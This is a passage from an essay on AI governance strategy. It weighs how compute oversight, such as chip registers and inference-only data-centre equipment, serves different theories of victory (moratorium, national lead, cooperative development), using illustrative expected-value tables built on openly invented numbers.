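The first explanation therefore fits US domestic policy better than US foreign policy. Officials are willing to track chips to keep them from China but have not been willing to make American companies report the clusters they own. They might change their minds if an unknown developer built a dangerous model on rented chips.

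## Which goals help under several overall plans

A chip register can appeal both to supporters of a national lead and to supporters of a slowdown. Such shared goals are easier to achieve, and they are a hedge for a funder who doesn't know which overall plan is right.

### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, a research group, divides a theory of victory into an endgame, the safe situation people hope to reach, and a strategy for getting there. The endgame has to last. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% annual chance of existential catastrophe amounts to about 63% over a century, so a plan that merely holds the risk at 1% a year will eventually fail. The endgame should also leave people free to decide later what role they want AI to play. The strategy has to be plausible and give people something to do, which rules out hoping that AI research hits an unexpected technical barrier.

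The group discusses three theories. Under a moratorium, countries agree to indefinitely stop developing AI beyond some threshold. Under an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, prevents anyone else from building a dangerous rival. Under defensive acceleration, governments and developers speed up protective technologies so that defense stays ahead of attack.

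*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three nearer-term strategies that roughly match these theories. In a Global Moratorium, governments slow or stop the most advanced AI development to gain time. In Strategic Advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over its AI companies, in law or in practice, and races for a dominant position. In Cooperative Development, many developers work under regulation and build defensive technology first.

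The choice among the three strategies depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could replace any remote worker. If alignment is easy and that point is more than 20 years away, Cooperative Development looks best. If alignment is easy but that point is less than five years away, the case for Strategic Advantage is stronger. If alignment is very hard, only a moratorium is likely to work, unless there is a lot of time. People who want the same outcome can hold different theories of victory because they disagree about facts that nobody can yet settle.

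### Where compute oversight fits

People with opposing plans have shared an intermediate goal before. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that an international authority control all uranium. He thought the United States could use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose this control, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and wanted countries to join a world government. Convergence Analysis treats both proposals as routes to central control of nuclear weapons. Both would have required someone to keep track of uranium.

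Plans for AI overlap in a similar way. In a guest post for AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh sorts the possibilities into Plans A to D. Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow down. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and then uses it for alignment research. In Plan C, a company with some concern about alignment gathers as much compute as possible so that it can slow down later. In Plan D, the leading company isn't concerned about alignment. Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest but the least likely.

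The table rates compute oversight under each kind of plan. The ratings are rough judgments, with separate ones for monitoring and control because the two often differ.

| Plan | Monitoring compute | Controlling compute |
|---|---|---|
| Global moratorium, or Plan A | Necessary | Necessary |
| AI leviathan, Strategic Advantage, or Plan B | Useful for finding rival projects | Useful against rivals, harmful if it slows the leading project |
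| Defensive acceleration, or Cooperative Development | Useful as an early warning | Useful against careless developers, harmful if it slows defensive work |
| Company-led race, as in Plans C and D | Neutral unless officials can act on the reports | Harmful to Plan C if it limits the more careful company |

Compute oversight is essential only in the first row. A moratorium would need strong international institutions that effectively control who can get and use compute. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* cites existing export controls, which governments could build on, as a reason to think a moratorium is easier than it looks. That seems too optimistic, because export controls restrict foreign buyers, whereas a moratorium would have to restrain companies at home. The US government has been much less willing to do that.

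Control over chips can also help a plan by giving governments something to offer. Belfield describes four institutions for governing AI, including domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and a partnership between allied governments and companies. In all four, access to advanced chips is a key incentive to take part.

Some other goals may be as widely useful as compute oversight. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares nine overall plans and finds that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of them. A bigger American lead over China is less widely useful, because some of the plans are meant to preserve a balance of power between countries. Convergence Analysis suggests that public awareness of AI risk and more capable governance organizations might also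 help under several plans.

Even cybersecurity is more contentious in its details. Marsh lists data centers secure enough to resist foreign governments among the policies he is unsure about. Nearly everyone can accept "better security" as a goal partly because it doesn't specify how much security or who would be locked out, and the same is true of "compute oversight".

### A comparison with invented numbers

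A simple calculation shows how a goal can do well across several plans. Every number in it is invented. Suppose the world will follow one of three plans: national rules for developers (probability 0.4), an international slowdown (0.3) or resilience (0.3). Achieving domestic compute oversight would be worth 3, 2 and 2 units of benefit under these plans. Preparing for a treaty would be worth 0, 6 and 1. The expected values are:

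Compute oversight: 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.4

Treaty preparation: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.1

Oversight comes out slightly ahead. If news makes a slowdown more likely, so that the probabilities become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, oversight falls to 2.2 and treaty preparation rises to 3.8. If the other two plans keep their relative odds, treaty preparation overtakes oversight well before that, once the chance of a slowdown passes about 35%. Surely no funder can tell a 30% chance from a 35% chance, so funders shouldn't put much weight on the original ranking.

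Adding two more goals shows why people may endorse oversight without putting it first.

| Goal | National rules | Slowdown | Resilience | Expected value at 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Expected value at 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute oversight | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Treaty preparation | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Audits of developers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Stronger defenses | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

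With the original probabilities, oversight has the highest expected value of the four goals. But someone certain that the world will follow national rules would choose audits, someone certain of a slowdown would choose treaty preparation, and someone certain of resilience would choose stronger defenses. Oversight would be the second choice of all three, so in a survey they would all approve of it but none would fund it first. This resembles the mild support GovAI found for registering training runs.

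This also means that wide support isn't enough to decide how to spend a limited budget. An uncertain funder might reasonably choose oversight, but a specialist with good reasons to expect a slowdown would be wrong to drop treaty work just because oversight is more popular.

### What the sum leaves out

All the values in the table are zero or higher, but in practice a goal can do harm under some plans. If oversight slowed the developers of defensive tools, it might be worth −2 under resilience instead of 2. Its expected value would then fall from 2.4 to 1.2, the lowest of the four. Export controls are harder to assess because they could help or hurt the same plan. They give the United States leverage over China, but Marsh argues that they might also make China less interested in a deal. Controls might therefore help if China is the reluctant party and hurt if both countries are nearly ready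 to agree.

Some goals are worth much less without others. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance* says that governments have no shared understanding of which AI goals depend on, conflict with or support one another. Treaty preparation is one example, because a treaty that nobody can verify may be worth little. Suppose treaty preparation is worth 6 under a slowdown if governments have compute oversight, but only 1 if they don't. Without oversight, its expected value is then 0.6 at the original probabilities. For a funder who knows that others will prepare the treaty, adding oversight is worth 3.9, which is its own 2.4 plus the 1.5 it adds to the treaty's value. This is a better argument for oversight than its average score, but it applies only if someone is working on a treaty.

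Oversight depends on officials who understand what they oversee. Marsh therefore proposes hiring more technical experts and creating a joint committee of Congress on artificial general intelligence, which could work for two years and subpoena company leaders. He acknowledges that better-staffed agencies could issue bad rules or help the executive concentrate power, but considers this a minor drawback.

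The expected values also apply only if a goal is achieved, and a grant only changes the chance of that. Suppose another $1 million would raise the chance of achieving oversight by one percentage point, because several groups already work on it, and the chance of completing treaty preparation by three points, because hardly anyone works on it. At the original values, the grant for oversight is worth 0.024 units (0.01 × 2.4) and the grant for treaty preparation is worth 0.063 (0.03 × 2.1). The more neglected goal is therefore the better use of the money, even though achieving it is worth less.

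According to *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a failed moratorium could do more harm than no attempt if it mainly slowed the most careful developers. A chip register carries less of this risk, because even incomplete records are useful to investigators.

The plans may also share a weakness. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, CSET, 2025) suggests comparing proposals by the assumptions they share. All the favorable ratings for compute oversight assume that dangerous AI needs more hardware than people can easily hide. If better algorithms make that false, oversight loses value under every plan at once, so good ratings under several plans don't protect against this risk. Training officials to understand AI is less exposed to it, because their knowledge would still be useful if the relevant hardware changed.

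For some goals, spreading effort is the wrong approach. Convergence Analysis suggests that if few measures serve several theories, it may be better to go "all in" on one theory or a few compatible ones. A moratorium, for example, needs a treaty, inspectors and a way to respond to violations, and a funder who pays for a little of everything may end up with none of them working.

### Does monitoring keep options open?

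Supporters of compute oversight can argue that nobody has to pick a plan yet. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt AI development before deciding whether to use it. A country that knows where its chips are can later regulate them, agree to mutual inspections with a rival, or leave the chips unregulated.

This argument is stronger because some plans are hard to abandon. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* considers Cooperative Development the most flexible, since a government can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium. Strategic Advantage is hard to reverse because a race destroys the trust that an agreement would need. Ending a moratorium is also dangerous if chips have kept improving during it, because developers could suddenly run new methods on much faster hardware.

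Marsh also expects a deal to become harder to verify the longer governments wait, because China is building its own chip supply chain and there are more chips to find every year. He wants the United States to start a register now, using intelligence agencies to look for foreign clusters and existing legal powers to count domestic ones. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that there is less urgency, because AI itself could help countries set up verification quickly, late in the process. On that view, governments should mostly prepare plans and build relationships now, without changing policy. But even very capable AI systems might be unable to reconstruct sales records that nobody kept.

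The main reply is that a government with a new power will find uses for it. A president could use the register that inspectors need for a treaty to identify which data centers to take over for a national project. Marsh discusses laws that would let the federal government consolidate compute to extend the American lead, and worries that such steps would escalate the race. Officials who had never seen a full list of clusters might not consider consolidation practical. With the list, they might move toward Strategic Advantage, the plan that is hardest to abandon. The register would then have limited other people's options, even though it preserved the government's.

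The 2023 reporting duty for large clusters didn't last, so monitoring does not always lead to more control. But most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers became permanent. The difference may be that the reporting duty had barely started and few officials relied on it.

The reply is more convincing against tools of control than against records. Marsh also wants public money for equipment that could convert a data center to inference only, so that a treaty would not force companies to unplug the chips that earn most of their revenue. A few thousand installers and auditors would fit and check the equipment, and a converted site would run only models on an approved list. Whoever kept the list would decide which AI systems the site's customers could use, which would make it easier for officials to punish their critics.

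*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes dividing this kind of power between countries. Its system would include collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, let one country intervene alone, partly to prevent the monitoring body from becoming tyrannical. This might restrain an international agency, but it would do little to stop a government from misusing its domestic register, and a country that intervened alone could start a war.

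A government can prepare for a treaty without installing a switch in every data center. It could keep a chip register and test the inference-only equipment at a few small sites, but require a new law for wider use so that legislators could still refuse. This would save some of the time a treaty would need.
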